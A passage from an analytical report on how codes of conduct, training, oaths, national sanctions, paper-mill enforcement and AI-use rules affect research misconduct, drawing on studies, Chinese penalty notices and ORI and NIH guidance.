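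Colleagues notice a scandal and move away from it, but Azoulay, Furman and their coauthors did not examine whether those colleagues also become more careful or more honest. To find out, one could screen images in papers published before and after each scandal, both from the retracted authors' departments and from similar departments elsewhere. The comparison would have to use the share of papers with manipulated images rather than the number, because a field that scientists are leaving will produce fewer fakes even if nobody in it has become more honest.

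## Codes of conduct and training without penalties

Debarment and retraction reach few scientists, while a code of conduct can reach all of them at little cost. Even without penalties, a code might change behaviour. A doctoral student may learn from it that copying three sentences from a paper is plagiarism even if she cites the paper. A form for listing each author's contribution may remind her of the authorship rules when she is about to add her head of department as an author. A technician who sees a colleague delete awkward data points can cite a written rule instead of a personal opinion.

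Codes and training without penalties are unlikely to stop someone who knows the rule, remembers it and works unobserved, and most fabrication happens under those conditions. Codes are therefore likely to do more about plagiarism and authorship than about invented data.

### Teaching the rules

The most thorough assessment of integrity training is *Interventions to prevent misconduct and promote integrity in research and publication* (Marusic, Wager and colleagues, 2016), a review for Cochrane, which publishes strict summaries of medical evidence. Marusic and colleagues screened nearly 21,000 records and kept 31 studies with 9,571 participants; 15 of the studies were randomised trials. Most participants were undergraduates, 21 of the studies dealt with plagiarism, and none tested a way to reduce fabrication or falsification. Marusic and colleagues rated the evidence as very low quality, because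 most of the trials were at risk of bias, the groups were usually small, and student essays are indirect evidence of how researchers behave.

Training had little lasting effect on knowledge. In one randomised trial, researchers who took a course in research ethics, online or in person, knew more immediately afterwards, but the gain had disappeared three months later. Training changed attitudes in some studies but not in others. In another trial, students who read a detailed explanation of plagiarism rated copying as more serious than students who read a short warning or nothing, but they were no more likely to think it necessary to cite sources.

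The results for conduct are better, though they come almost entirely from studies of student plagiarism. Nine studies found that active training reduced plagiarism, four found no reduction and one had mixed results. Practice seemed to help more than lectures. A short session on paraphrasing improved students' assignments in one randomised trial, but an interactive online module made no difference in another.

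Two of these studies also tested warnings. Croatian researchers told one group of medical students that they would check essays for plagiarism and penalise it. Those students copied less than earlier students who had received no warning, and less than students who had only received an explanation of plagiarism. That favours deterrence over education, but the students were not assigned to groups at random. In a randomised trial elsewhere, warning students that software would check their essays had no effect.

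Wager and Marusic suggested reasons for these results in *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (Retraction Watch, 2016). (Wager was on the board of Retraction Watch's parent organisation.) They said that definitions of plagiarism are technical, so people can break the rules without knowing it, and that software makes a small change in copying easy to measure. Most researchers already know about other kinds of misconduct, so ignorance probably doesn't cause it. Wager and Marusic feared that universities were wasting some of the money they spent on compulsory courses, which had become "a bit of a 'tick box' exercise".

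Trials on fabrication are lacking partly because they would need so many participants. Suppose 2% of researchers would fabricate data during a trial and a course cuts that to 1%. The trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the investigators would have to uncover every case of fabrication. Half the randomised trials in the Cochrane review had 211 participants or fewer in total.

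### Do researchers know the rules already?

Doctoral candidates at Leiden rated the Dutch code without reading it first, so their answers help show how much ignorance there is to remove. Pet and colleagues collected the answers during a compulsory course, and 73% of those eligible agreed to share them, so the sample probably isn't limited to enthusiasts. On a five-point scale, 83% of the ratings for clarity and 77% of those for relevance were in the top two points. Of the candidates, 88% called fabricating data research misconduct, and Pet and colleagues suspect that the others misread the question or answered carelessly.

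Most candidates took breaches more seriously than the code does for 34 of the 61 standards, and less seriously for only one.

Candidates could know a rule and still see people around them break it. The standard they most often saw broken requires every author to have made a real intellectual contribution. About a third of candidates, and nearly half of those in the medical faculty, said they had often seen people break it. This standard wasn't among the five that candidates found least clear or the five they found least relevant. The survey can't show whether the code improved anybody's conduct, but it suggests that stating the authorship rule more clearly would not solve the problem.

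The Dutch code also has a chapter on what institutions owe their researchers, including training and support. Lex Bouter, an Amsterdam epidemiologist who studies research integrity, puts more weight on how universities judge people for promotion. In *What Research Institutions Can Do to Foster Research Integrity* (2020), he argues that counting publications and citations gives researchers the message that only these matter, and describes the evidence on integrity interventions as scarce and often "of poor quality, negative or both".

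### Norms, training and written policies

A code might work more slowly, by shaping what scientists believe they ought to do. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, looked for signs of this in a 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. Respondents reported how often they had used eight questionable practices over the previous three years, such as withholding results that weakened their own theory. They also rated their agreement with traditional scientific ideals, such as considering all new evidence.

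Commitment to the ideals had the strongest link with conduct among the attitudes and workplace conditions that could be compared on the same scale. Researchers one standard deviation more committed than average scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on questionable practices. This link is still weak, accounting for roughly 2% of the variation between people. The Dutch national survey found a similar pattern. But researchers who engage in questionable practices may come to expect less of other scientists, so their conduct may partly shape their commitment to the ideals.

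Training did worse. Researchers who said their workplace gave everyone proper integrity training scored about 0.02 lower, and even that difference disappeared once Brooker and Allum accounted for how collegial and free of harmful pressure the workplace was. Researchers reported only whether their workplace offered training, so the result can't show how attending it affected people.

Researchers who said their institution had no statement on research integrity scored 0.09 higher on questionable practices than those who knew it had one. Researchers who didn't know whether it had one scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher. If reading the statement improved conduct, the unsure researchers should have scored closer to those without one. The gap more likely comes from other differences between institutions that write such statements and those that don't, although some of the unsure researchers may have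 known the rules from elsewhere.

Fair procedures for detecting and punishing breaches, along with someone to consult in confidence, had a slightly stronger link than training did (0.08 lower, or 0.05 after accounting for the working environment). Differences between institutions accounted for under 1% of the variation in questionable practices, and differences between countries for under 2%. Noise in self-reports exaggerates the differences between individuals, but these figures still suggest that one university's code is unlikely to make its staff behave much better than another's.

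### Reminders at the moment of choice

People can know a rule and fail to think of it when it matters. The most direct test of whether a code helps them remember comes from software. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas, many based on questions programmers had posted online.

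Participants imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the ACM code was central to its culture and saw a short version, with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only during inspections. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code chose to write software that would evade a test, compared with 38% of those who had not.

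The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. With about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code moved roughly 27 in every 100 people to the other answer. Some dilemmas also left almost no room for improvement. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken company data home on a personal drive. The control group also received a reminder, since it too was told that the company cared about ethics.

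McNamara and colleagues based their design on an experiment by Cleek and Leonard, who had found no significant effect of corporate codes on business students. Nobody seems to have repeated McNamara's experiment with the ACM code since. In other fields, though, several experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

An incidental finding was more encouraging. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. A story about a company that got caught may influence people more than a list of principles, or students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

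Promising to be honest takes more commitment than reading a code of conduct. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good*, tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their own income and paid 35% of the reported amount as a tax that went to the Red Cross. They faced no penalty for lying. Without an oath, 31.3% under-reported their income. With the most effective oath, in which participants promised honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task", 18.5% did. With a vaguer promise to be honest "in this study", 27.5% did.

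Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect, and the average gain in honesty across all 21 was small (0.09 standard deviations). Participants were slightly more honest if they took the oath just before reporting their income than if they took it before the sorting task (a difference of 0.07). That difference is almost as large as the average effect of the oaths, though Zickfeld and colleagues treat it as too small to matter. If a promise weakens over one short task, a code that a scientist signs on the first day of a job probably has little effect years later.

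The effect of oaths varies in ways that matter for research:

- In *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a series of experiments, an oath reduced cheating by 0.13 standard deviations overall but increased it in one experiment. Field tests on tax, exams and insurance have had mixed results or none.
- *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that an oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, with a much stronger effect on selfish lies than on lies that benefit both sides. Adding an undeserving co-author is a lie of the second sort.
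- Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found that an oath greatly increased truth-telling, but that people who broke it avoided detectable lies and turned to ambiguity. A scientist who did the same might give up inventing data and report results selectively instead.

The best-known claim about promises came from a partly fraudulent paper. Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in 2012 that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form than at the bottom. In their field study, car insurance customers who signed first reported driving more miles, which would raise their premiums. *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, a later paper on insurance fraud, cited the study as evidence that honesty statements work. In 2020 the original team and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect.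 The following year, the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada showed that the mileage data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the paper.

Mazar and Ariely also co-authored the Zickfeld study, with many others, but Zickfeld alone managed and analysed its data. The study provides no evidence for the claim about where to sign, because every oath in it came before the report.

Two randomised trials at a general medical journal, both co-written by Marusic and included in the Cochrane review, tested a reminder on working scientists. Authors declared their contributions on different versions of a form, and fewer fell short of the standard authorship criteria when the form stated how many contributions they needed. Marusic and colleagues see this as evidence that a form's design affects how truthfully authors describe their work. But stating the requirement also tells undeserving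 authors what to claim, and the trials can't rule out that some made false claims as a result.

### Grounds for a colleague to object

Colleagues are well placed to notice misconduct, and a written rule might make it easier for them to speak up. A randomised trial published in 1998 and included in the Cochrane review tested this with graduate students. They read about a professor who took first authorship of a paper based on a student's dissertation, and some also read a professional policy that favoured the student. Reading the policy made men more likely to say they would report the professor and women less likely, although it made the women think worse of what the professor did. It did not change what students expected to happen if they complained. Few people responded to the study and the situation was hypothetical, but the result suggests that clearer rules don't necessarily produce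 more complaints.

A complaint also needs somebody to act on it. The National Academies' *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017) describes an analysis by DuBois and colleagues in which 28% of misconduct cases involved an earlier report that had failed to stop the wrongdoing.

Specialists in AI ethics have run into the same limit. The 26 industry practitioners interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) could get products changed by appealing to regulation or product quality, but those arguments were not enough to win action on wider ethical concerns. According to studies cited in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), developers often agree with ethical guidelines without applying them.

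### What a code changes

The best evidence that promises and training change conduct comes from studies of small lies told soon after an oath and of copying in student essays. Knowledge gained in training tends to fade, and attitudes shift unpredictably. The Cochrane review found no trials on fabrication, so the claim that a code or a course prevents it lacks trial evidence.

A code may be more useful alongside penalties than in place of them. The National Academies describe funding agencies' frustration when a young researcher claims nobody taught them not to copy text and the university insists that it did. Training takes away that excuse, and a signed code or a course certificate gives an investigating committee evidence of what the accused knew. The National Academies still doubt that education is enough as the main tool against misconduct.

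## National sanction regimes and their effect on fraud

Some governments back their research integrity codes with law, and others leave enforcement to universities. If the threat of punishment deters scientists who have never faced an investigation, they should commit less fraud where the law backs that threat. Nobody seems to have tested this by introducing a law in some places but not others and measuring fraud directly. The best evidence comes from comparing countries.

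### Screened images, country by country

Comparing countries by retraction counts would mislead, because a country that investigates more also retracts more. *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis* (Fanelli, Costas and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by using the image survey of Bik, Casadevall and Fang, who joined the team. The team took the survey's largest uniform part, 8,138 papers published in *PLoS ONE* in 2013 and 2014, of which screeners had found problematic image duplications in 346. It matched each of the 346 with two controls, the nearest papers published before and after it in which the screeners had found nothing wrong. The team registered its predictions and methods in advance.

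In 83 of the papers with duplicated images, the same picture appeared twice without changes, which may be a labelling mistake. In 186, somebody had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy, and in 77 somebody had cut, patched or otherwise altered it. Fanelli and colleagues reasoned that a deterrent should affect the last two groups but not honest mistakes. As expected, the simple duplications had almost no link with any factor they tested, so the main results concern the other 263 papers.

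The team assigned each paper's first and last authors to the country where they usually worked and sorted the countries by their misconduct rules. Three countries (the United States, Denmark and Norway) had national rules with legal force, and authors there had significantly lower odds of publishing a manipulated image. Thirteen countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and China, had national policies without legal force. Others, such as India, France and Spain, left policy to individual institutions. Both of these weaker arrangements tended to be associated with more manipulation.

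Taken at face value, this is what deterrence theory predicts, and it comes from a sample that doesn't depend on anybody complaining.

### What else separates the countries

But legal force is only one of many differences between the United States and China. Fanelli and colleagues also classified countries by how they rewarded publication and by academic culture, following a theory that fraud thrives where laboratory heads are all-powerful and the state provides little oversight. The table shows those classifications beside the results for first authors.

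| Country | Misconduct policy | Reward for publishing | Academic culture | Manipulated images, compared with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | national, legal force | career | egalitarian | (baseline) |
| Japan | national, no legal force | not classified | hierarchical | significantly lower |
| Germany | national, no legal force | career | intermediate | lower, but could be chance |
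| Australia | national, no legal force | university funding | not classified | lower, but could be chance |
| China | national, no legal force | cash | hierarchical | 3.0 times the odds |
| India | institutional only | not classified | not classified | 4.8 times the odds |

Japan has a policy without legal force and, by this classification, the riskiest academic culture, yet it was the only country that did significantly better than the United States. Germany and Australia also have unenforceable policies and did at least as well as the United States. Belgium and Austria looked worse, but they had too few papers to judge. Among rich countries, then, there is little sign that legal force makes a difference. China probably accounts for much of the poor record of unenforceable policies, and India for much of the poor record of institutional policies.

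The "legal force" group also includes few cases from Denmark and Norway, so the estimate mostly compares the United States with everyone else. Neither Denmark nor Norway had the five problem papers needed to be included in the check that gave each country its own baseline rate.

Cash rewards are the most obvious rival explanation. China, South Korea and Turkey paid researchers individually for publications, and authors there had higher odds of manipulation. China and South Korea also had unenforceable policies. In the model that included both factors, legally enforceable policies were still associated with lower odds and cash rewards with higher odds, which gives the law some support. But once the cash variable accounts for China, South Korea and Turkey, the law's apparent benefit rests largely on comparing the United States with India and other poorer countries, which also differ from it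 in laboratory equipment, training and access to experienced supervisors.

Fanelli and colleagues warn that cash rewards for publishing may also reflect what a research community values rather than cause anyone to cheat. Countries that tie careers or university funding to publications had average or lower odds of manipulation, contrary to the usual view that career pressure encourages fraud. The United States is in the first group and Denmark and Norway are in the second, so the same three countries make both misconduct laws and publication pressure seem to reduce manipulation.

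The mechanism is also doubtful. By the rough estimate made earlier, an American who has faked data runs a yearly risk of a federal finding somewhere between 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 14,500. So small a threat seems unlikely to cut fraud substantially by fear alone. The law could also work by obliging every university that takes federal money to have an integrity officer and a procedure, which makes it easier for colleagues to complain. Fanelli and colleagues offer a third possibility, that scientists in countries with such laws hold themselves to higher standards anyway, and they say that their study cannot prove cause and effect.

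Among collaborations spread over similar distances, larger teams had lower odds of manipulation. This fits the idea that co-authors who can see each other's work restrain each other, regardless of the law.

### The same question asked of retractions

An earlier study with the same first author, *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 neighbouring papers from the same journals. It also examined 2,226 papers that their authors had corrected. Retractions were less likely in countries with legally enforced misconduct policies and, in some of the analyses, more likely in countries that paid cash for publications. Corrections had no clear link with any type of policy, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the differences in retractions between countries.

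The two studies disagree. Institutional policies were associated with fewer retractions, about as clearly as legal ones were, but not with fewer manipulated images. German and Australian authors had more retractions than Americans but, if anything, fewer manipulated images. Both disagreements make sense if retractions partly measure how hard a country looks for bad papers. German institutions, for example, may pursue them more thoroughly. The image study deserves more weight for that reason.

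In the retraction study, Fanelli and two co-authors acknowledge that there are too few countries to separate the effect of policy from that of incentives or culture. The image study has the same limitation, and more papers would not solve it.

### Thirty-one Chinese provinces

Comparing regions of a single country removes some of these differences. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2024), in *Evaluation of research integrity policy*, treated the introduction of integrity policies in China as a natural experiment and followed retractions in all 31 mainland provincial-level regions from 2013 to 2022. Their method allows for nationwide shocks, such as a publisher's mass retraction, that affect some provinces more than others. They found that the policies raised the number of retracted papers by about 10.8. The increase was about 15.2 in central and western China, with no significant effect in the east and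 northeast.

Yao and colleagues interpret the increase as evidence that the policies work, because universities and journals were removing bad papers that would otherwise have stood. It could also mean that the policies failed to deter fraud, since more fraud came to light after them than before.

Retraction figures can't show whether the policy deterred fraud, because better detection raises retractions just as more fraud does. Publication dates would help to separate the two, since a policy can't have deterred fraud in papers published before it. A fair comparison would follow papers written before and after the change for the same number of years, and screening the images in both sets would be better still. The regional difference is also hard to interpret, because Eastern universities may have been checking papers already or the policy may have changed nothing there.

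### Named offenders and longer bans

The images that Fanelli and colleagues studied date from before China toughened its sanctions. In 2018 the government announced plans to "record and assess" the conduct of scientists and institutions, according to a Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, *China issues rules to get tough on academic integrity* (2018). In August 2022, 22 national bodies jointly issued rules with 14 kinds of sanction. Xu and Hu (2025), in *Reckoning with Retractions in Research Funding Reviews*, add that the consequences can extend beyond science to employment, loans and business. They also find the 2022 rules vague. The rules require a funding ban to be proportional to the offence but give no method for calculating the ban's length, and they include an undefined category of "other" breaches.

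In China, hospitals and universities usually investigate their own staff, and the authorities publish selected results with names. Some penalties are far heavier than the usual three years in the United States. In July 2026 the National Health Commission published 28 cases of misconduct in medical papers. One corresponding author received a lifetime ban from state-funded research for falsified records and undeserved authorship (光明网, *涉数据造假、论文买卖等 国家卫健委通报28起医学论文造假违规案例*, 2026). In another case, the hospital barred the corresponding author for ten years and the first author for three over bought data, and cleared the remaining co-author by name. Clearing the co-author publicly matters because innocent co-authors elsewhere often suffer for a colleague's fraud.

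Twelve more cases followed on 5 November, all involving paper mills. *严重学术造假！国家卫健委通报一批调查处理结果* (2026), on the news site ScienceNet (科学网), reproduces the notice. One physician, who had bought a breast cancer paper published in September 2017, was barred from state research funding for ten years and from promotion for six. The notice came out nine years after the paper. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, a penalty delayed that long has about 42% of the weight of an immediate one. A researcher at another hospital received a five-year ban for buying data, even though the paper it was meant for was never published.

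Bans on promotion probably matter more than bans on funding here. Many of the offenders are hospital doctors who may never have applied for a grant and who publish mainly to get a better job title.

Published penalties used to be milder. *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examined notices covering 550 Chinese medical papers from June 2021 to May 2022. Institutions held 1,462 of the 2,584 authors responsible. They imposed 545 formal warnings and 252 funding bans, and entered only 11 people in the national database of serious misconduct. In the first four cases of the November 2026 notice, every main offender was entered in the database. The comparison is rough because that notice covers only cases the commission regards as serious.

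An entry in the database can affect a scientist's career for years. Officials consult it when they award grants and prizes and when the national academies elect members, according to a vice-minister of science quoted in China National Radio's (央广网) *科技部：会同有关部门持续打击买卖论文等违规行为* (2026).

Severity also depends on rank. In *The Punishment Intensity for Research Misconduct and Its Related Factors*, Tang (2024) used 12 experts' ratings of how harsh each type of penalty is to score the punishments of 815 hospital researchers whom the ministry named in 2021. Among those who had fabricated or falsified data, people with senior titles received lighter punishments than everyone below them. For ghostwritten papers, rank made no significant difference. The study of 343 ORI cases found no such pattern in American penalties. If Chinese hospitals protect their senior staff, the people with the most influence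 over a laboratory have the least reason to fear punishment. Tang therefore argues for independent investigators.

Even senior scientists at elite universities can lose their positions, though. In May 2026, Tongji University in Shanghai removed a dean from his post and dismissed the lead author of a cancer study in *Nature* after confirming that it contained fabricated data, according to Caixin's *Elite Chinese University Fires Researchers Over Faked Nature Study* (2026).

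### The audit and the threat to universities

Retractions by a foreign publisher set off the largest crackdown, which took place in China. In 2023 Hindawi, a subsidiary of Wiley, retracted more than 9,600 papers, about 8,200 of them with a co-author in China, according to Briefly's *China to punish universities that fail to sanction research misconduct*, an excerpt from a *Nature* news story. The Chinese government responded in 2024 with a national audit that required universities to declare their retractions.

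Xu and Hu count 3,087 retractions of papers with Chinese affiliations in 2022, 9,801 in 2023 and 2,323 in 2024. The audit should not be credited with the drop of three-quarters, because the 2023 peak came from a clean-up by one publisher, Hindawi, and retractions fell when it ended. Without the Hindawi papers, the 2023 total would be roughly 1,600, which is lower than the 2024 figure.

A revised order from the science ministry (科技部), *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026), took effect on 20 March and covers research institutions and commercial service firms as well as individuals. Also in early 2026, the ministry told universities to investigate papers that international journals retract for misconduct. It said it would publish the results as a deterrent and punish institutions that hide or tolerate offences, but it did not specify the penalties.

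A 2019 article on the website of China's State Council, the country's cabinet, already mentioned budget cuts or judicial action for institutes that shield offenders. A 2020 article on the same site repeated the warning about budget cuts, and a ministry official complained in it that some institutions had deliberately prolonged investigations, hoping the controversy would fade.

The threat's effect depends on how easily the ministry can discover a cover-up. Suppose a university loses 5 units of reputation when a fraud is exposed, and a concealed fraud has a 10% chance of coming out. If it comes out, the university loses the same 5 units and must also pay the fine. The university is then better off concealing the fraud unless the fine exceeds 45 units. If a foreign journal has already retracted the paper, the ministry has the retraction notice and the chance of discovery is close to 100%, so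 even a small fine should be enough. This improves on earlier threats, but it does nothing about frauds that no journal has noticed, which universities still have every reason to conceal.

Specialists disagree about whether these sanctions change behaviour. Xinqu Zhang, a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong who studies Chinese higher education, thinks harsh measures could reduce misconduct if the authorities carry them out, because such measures remind people to consider the consequences. Stephen Gow of Edinburgh Napier University fears that rushed enforcement diverts effort into investigations and appeals and "saps morale". Both spoke to Times Higher Education for *China takes 'drastic' action to punish research plagiarism* (2024), after the ministry had named four researchers for plagiarised grant proposals and barred them from state projects for three years.

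Alicia Hennig of the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Sweden is even more sceptical. In Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct 'not a game changer'* (2026), she notes that Beijing has regulated academic misconduct since 2006, yet paper mills and high retraction rates persist. She blames the pressure to publish and universities' reluctance to damage their own reputations. Her point about incentives is persuasive, but persistent retractions are weak evidence that the rules failed, for the reason the provincial study illustrates. Xu and Hu also infer from rising retractions that the rules failed, and conclude that China should punish more, with funding bans calculated from each researcher's retraction record.

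Shanxi province's new rules, in force since 24 October 2026, are closer to Hennig's diagnosis. Sanctions run from warnings to permanent exclusion from provincial projects, but researchers can also end a risky project that has failed despite diligent work without a mark on their record, as 赵 (2026) reports in *山西出台科研诚信新规* for Science and Technology Daily. If faking usually follows failure, reducing the penalty for honest failure reduces the gain from faking and requires no policing. Another rule seems less wise because it gives fewer inspections to people and institutions with no recorded misconduct for three years, which rewards undetected cheats as well as honest scientists.

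Repeating the image screening would show more than any of these arguments. The same screeners could check *PLoS ONE* papers from 2013 and from recent years, comparing Chinese authors with authors in countries whose rules changed little. If China's penalties deter, manipulation should have fallen faster in the Chinese papers. The result would mislead if fakers, some of whom now buy their papers from professionals, had meanwhile learned to stop reusing images.

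### How paper mills spread the risk

The penalties described so far rest on the assumption that the person who commits the fraud also bears the consequences. When a paper mill produces the fraudulent paper, the customer named as its author is punished instead, and a funding ban does not affect the mill because it has no grants.

*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills*, by members of an international working group, describes mills that sell whole manuscripts or places on an author list. Some also sell peer review, replies to critics after publication, and citations. Investigators traced 450 papers to one mill, with more than 800 authors at 300 universities. That is one or two papers per university, so each integrity office would see what looked like an isolated lapse.

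Demand for bought papers is large. In the survey of trainee doctors in southwest China described earlier, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, had others write them, or written them for others. The commission's notices of July and November 2026 together cover 40 cases, and it has published others. Hospitals may have punished many more people quietly, but a trainee who knows several colleagues with bought papers will probably judge the risk by what happened to those colleagues.

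Paper mills also infiltrate journals. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors* describes one method, in which authors suggest reviewers who are really mill members using invented email addresses. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, found signs that some editors cooperate. They flagged 45 editors at *PLoS ONE*, 0.25% of the total, mostly because an improbable number of the papers they had accepted were later retracted or publicly criticized. These 45 handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones, and more than half had also written papers that the journal retracted.

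When enforcement makes one journal useless to a paper mill, the mill can move to another. Many universities give credit only for papers in journals listed by databases such as Scopus and Web of Science, so a journal loses its value to buyers when those databases drop it. Richardson and colleagues used archived web pages to follow the Academic Research and Development Association, a firm that advertises guaranteed publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus covered 39 of the firm's journals in 2020 and later dropped 13 of them, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals, so it was dropping the right ones. But in May 2021 the firm removed a group of dropped journals from its site and later replaced them with new ones, a practice Richardson and colleagues call "journal hopping".

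A paper mill that reuses a bank of images is more exposed than a lone fabricator, because a critic who recognises one image can find the other papers that share it. Richardson and colleagues connected 2,213 papers in this way, mostly in clusters that the same few publishers had printed at about the same time. These links are also why publishers now retract in bulk, with most retraction notices appearing in batches of more than ten. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the connected papers, even though critics had publicly documented the shared images.

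Chinese authorities have begun to act against suppliers as well as customers. The vice-minister said in September 2026 that they were punishing firms, websites and online shops that sell papers. In November the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main funder of basic research there, banned the use of its grants for page charges in journals that are blacklisted or on an official warning list. A foundation official explained that such journals depend on author fees, according to *以制度之力守护科研诚信底线* (操, 2026), another Science and Technology Daily report. The measure should hurt journals that depend on grant money, but it won't stop customers who pay from their own pockets, and a mill can move to a journal that isn't on the list yet.

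### Fraud that outgrows enforcement

Richardson and colleagues used specialists' lists of 32,786 suspect papers to estimate how fast paper mills are growing. The table gives their doubling times and the growth each implies over six years if the trend holds.

| | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
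| Papers criticised on the public review site PubPeer | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All scientific papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The first figure may be too high. Specialists are looking harder for mill papers with better software, and Richardson and colleagues accept that organised fraud may always have been large and only recently become visible. But experts agree that most mill papers remain undetected, and a mill that avoids the known signs won't appear on any list.

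If the trends are even roughly right, the buyer's risk is falling while the penalties get heavier. A bought paper's chance of retraction would fall over six years to about a fifth of its earlier level if retractions of mill papers grow only as fast as retractions in general. A ban would then have to be five times as severe to keep the expected penalty the same, which is impossible if the ban is already for life. Removing journals from databases also falls short, because Scopus and Web of Science each drop around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish papers from mills.

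## Rules for AI-assisted research

A chatbot can write the text of a fake paper, fill a table with plausible measurements and supply the references in an afternoon, so a researcher who wants one no longer has to buy it from a paper mill. Honest researchers use the same tools and sometimes unintentionally publish false material, such as references to articles that don't exist. Rules for AI-assisted research therefore have to deal with ordinary fraud that has become easier and with carelessness that looks very much like fraud.

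### What AI does to the expected penalty

In Becker's formula, cheating is worthwhile when G, its gain over honest work, exceeds p × S, the chance of punishment times its severity. AI raises G by making faking easier, but lowers it by making honest writing and analysis easier too. Faking has become much more attractive in a mouse laboratory, where honest work still takes months of breeding and weighing, but may be only slightly more attractive in a field where the work is mostly computation.

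The effect on p, the probability of detection, depends on the kind of fake. Software can now check every reference in thousands of papers, which would be too much work for a conference's volunteers. It is much less useful for detecting invented data. The screeners who found manipulated images in published papers mostly looked for duplicated pictures, and that method would miss a newly generated one.

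Misconduct also becomes harder to prove, because a finding requires evidence about the scientist's state of mind, and "the model made it up" is often believable. In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady expects unintentional fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to increase, and argues that research communities should set their standards in advance because intent is so hard to establish afterwards.

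The risk has therefore risen for careless users of AI and probably fallen for careful fabricators. S has barely changed in federal cases, but conferences and preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have added their own penalties, which are lighter and are imposed much sooner.

### When an invented reference is misconduct

ORI's August 2026 guidance on generative AI applies the existing definition of misconduct and creates no new offence. Under that definition, fabrication concerns data or results, so an invented reference counts as fabrication only if the reference is itself data. The University of Arizona's advice page for staff, *Generative AI in Research*, gives the literature review as the main example of such a case.

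Suppose a cardiologist's introduction cites three articles that a chatbot made up. Those references aren't her data, so ORI may well not treat them as fabrication, although the journal can still reject the paper. But if she pools 40 trials in a review and three of them don't exist, she has reported invented data.

In May, NIH warned in a joint post with ORI staff that presenting non-existent references "overtly as real" could be data fabrication, and made no exception for references that only supply background. The August version is more precise and more lenient toward careless authors.

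It is stricter about data. If researchers use AI to generate or process data and don't disclose it, or describe it inaccurately, a committee may treat that as evidence of fabrication or falsification. If an AI tool alters research data automatically, as some smartphone cameras alter pictures, the researcher has to prove that the change was an honest error. Disclosure helps the researcher's defence, but a disclosed use can still depart from what the field accepts.

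A committee must then establish what the researcher knew, since even recklessness requires indifference to a known risk. Under the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), a committee that finds recklessness cannot also find that the researcher acted knowingly or intentionally.

Most scientists have heard that chatbots invent references, but it is unclear whether this general awareness meets ORI's requirement that a researcher know of a risk "under the particular circumstances". An email from a co-author saying that a reference can't be found would probably meet it. Without a warning like that, a researcher who pasted in the model's output unread has a decent defence, even if they deliberately avoided checking it.

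AI can also leave better evidence of intent than fabrication by hand. A scientist who asks a chatbot for twenty realistic mouse weights creates a written record of the decision, which she wouldn't do if she made them up in her head. For this reason, the University of Arizona tells researchers to keep all their chat logs. But Ankura points out that the logs may sit on personal devices or in chat histories that soon disappear, and ORI does not specify which AI records to retain. The rule against destroying records after an accusation also doesn't cover someone who routinely deletes their chats before being accused.

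The Office of Research Integrity also tells committees that an AI detector's output cannot prove misconduct by itself. Even a perfect detector would show only that a machine wrote the words, and researchers can use a chatbot to write up sound data or fabricate data without one. The University of Arizona lists more useful evidence, including purchasing records, logs of access to shared equipment, and intermediate files from figure processing. For example, if purchasing records show that a laboratory bought 40 mice but reported results from 200, the committee has evidence of misconduct regardless of who wrote the paper.

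Honest researchers can protect themselves by checking their work and keeping a record of the checks. The Office of Research Integrity (2025) counts reasonable steps to ensure that the research was accurate as a sign of honest error. A dated note that somebody opened every cited article would be an easy way to document such a step.

### NIH's limits on applications and reviews

NIH can act on AI use without a misconduct finding. It refuses to consider grant applications that AI has substantially developed, because it doesn't regard them as the applicant's original ideas. It also forbids peer reviewers to use generative AI for their critiques. It accepts at most six applications a year naming the same principal investigator, partly because a growing number are written with AI tools.

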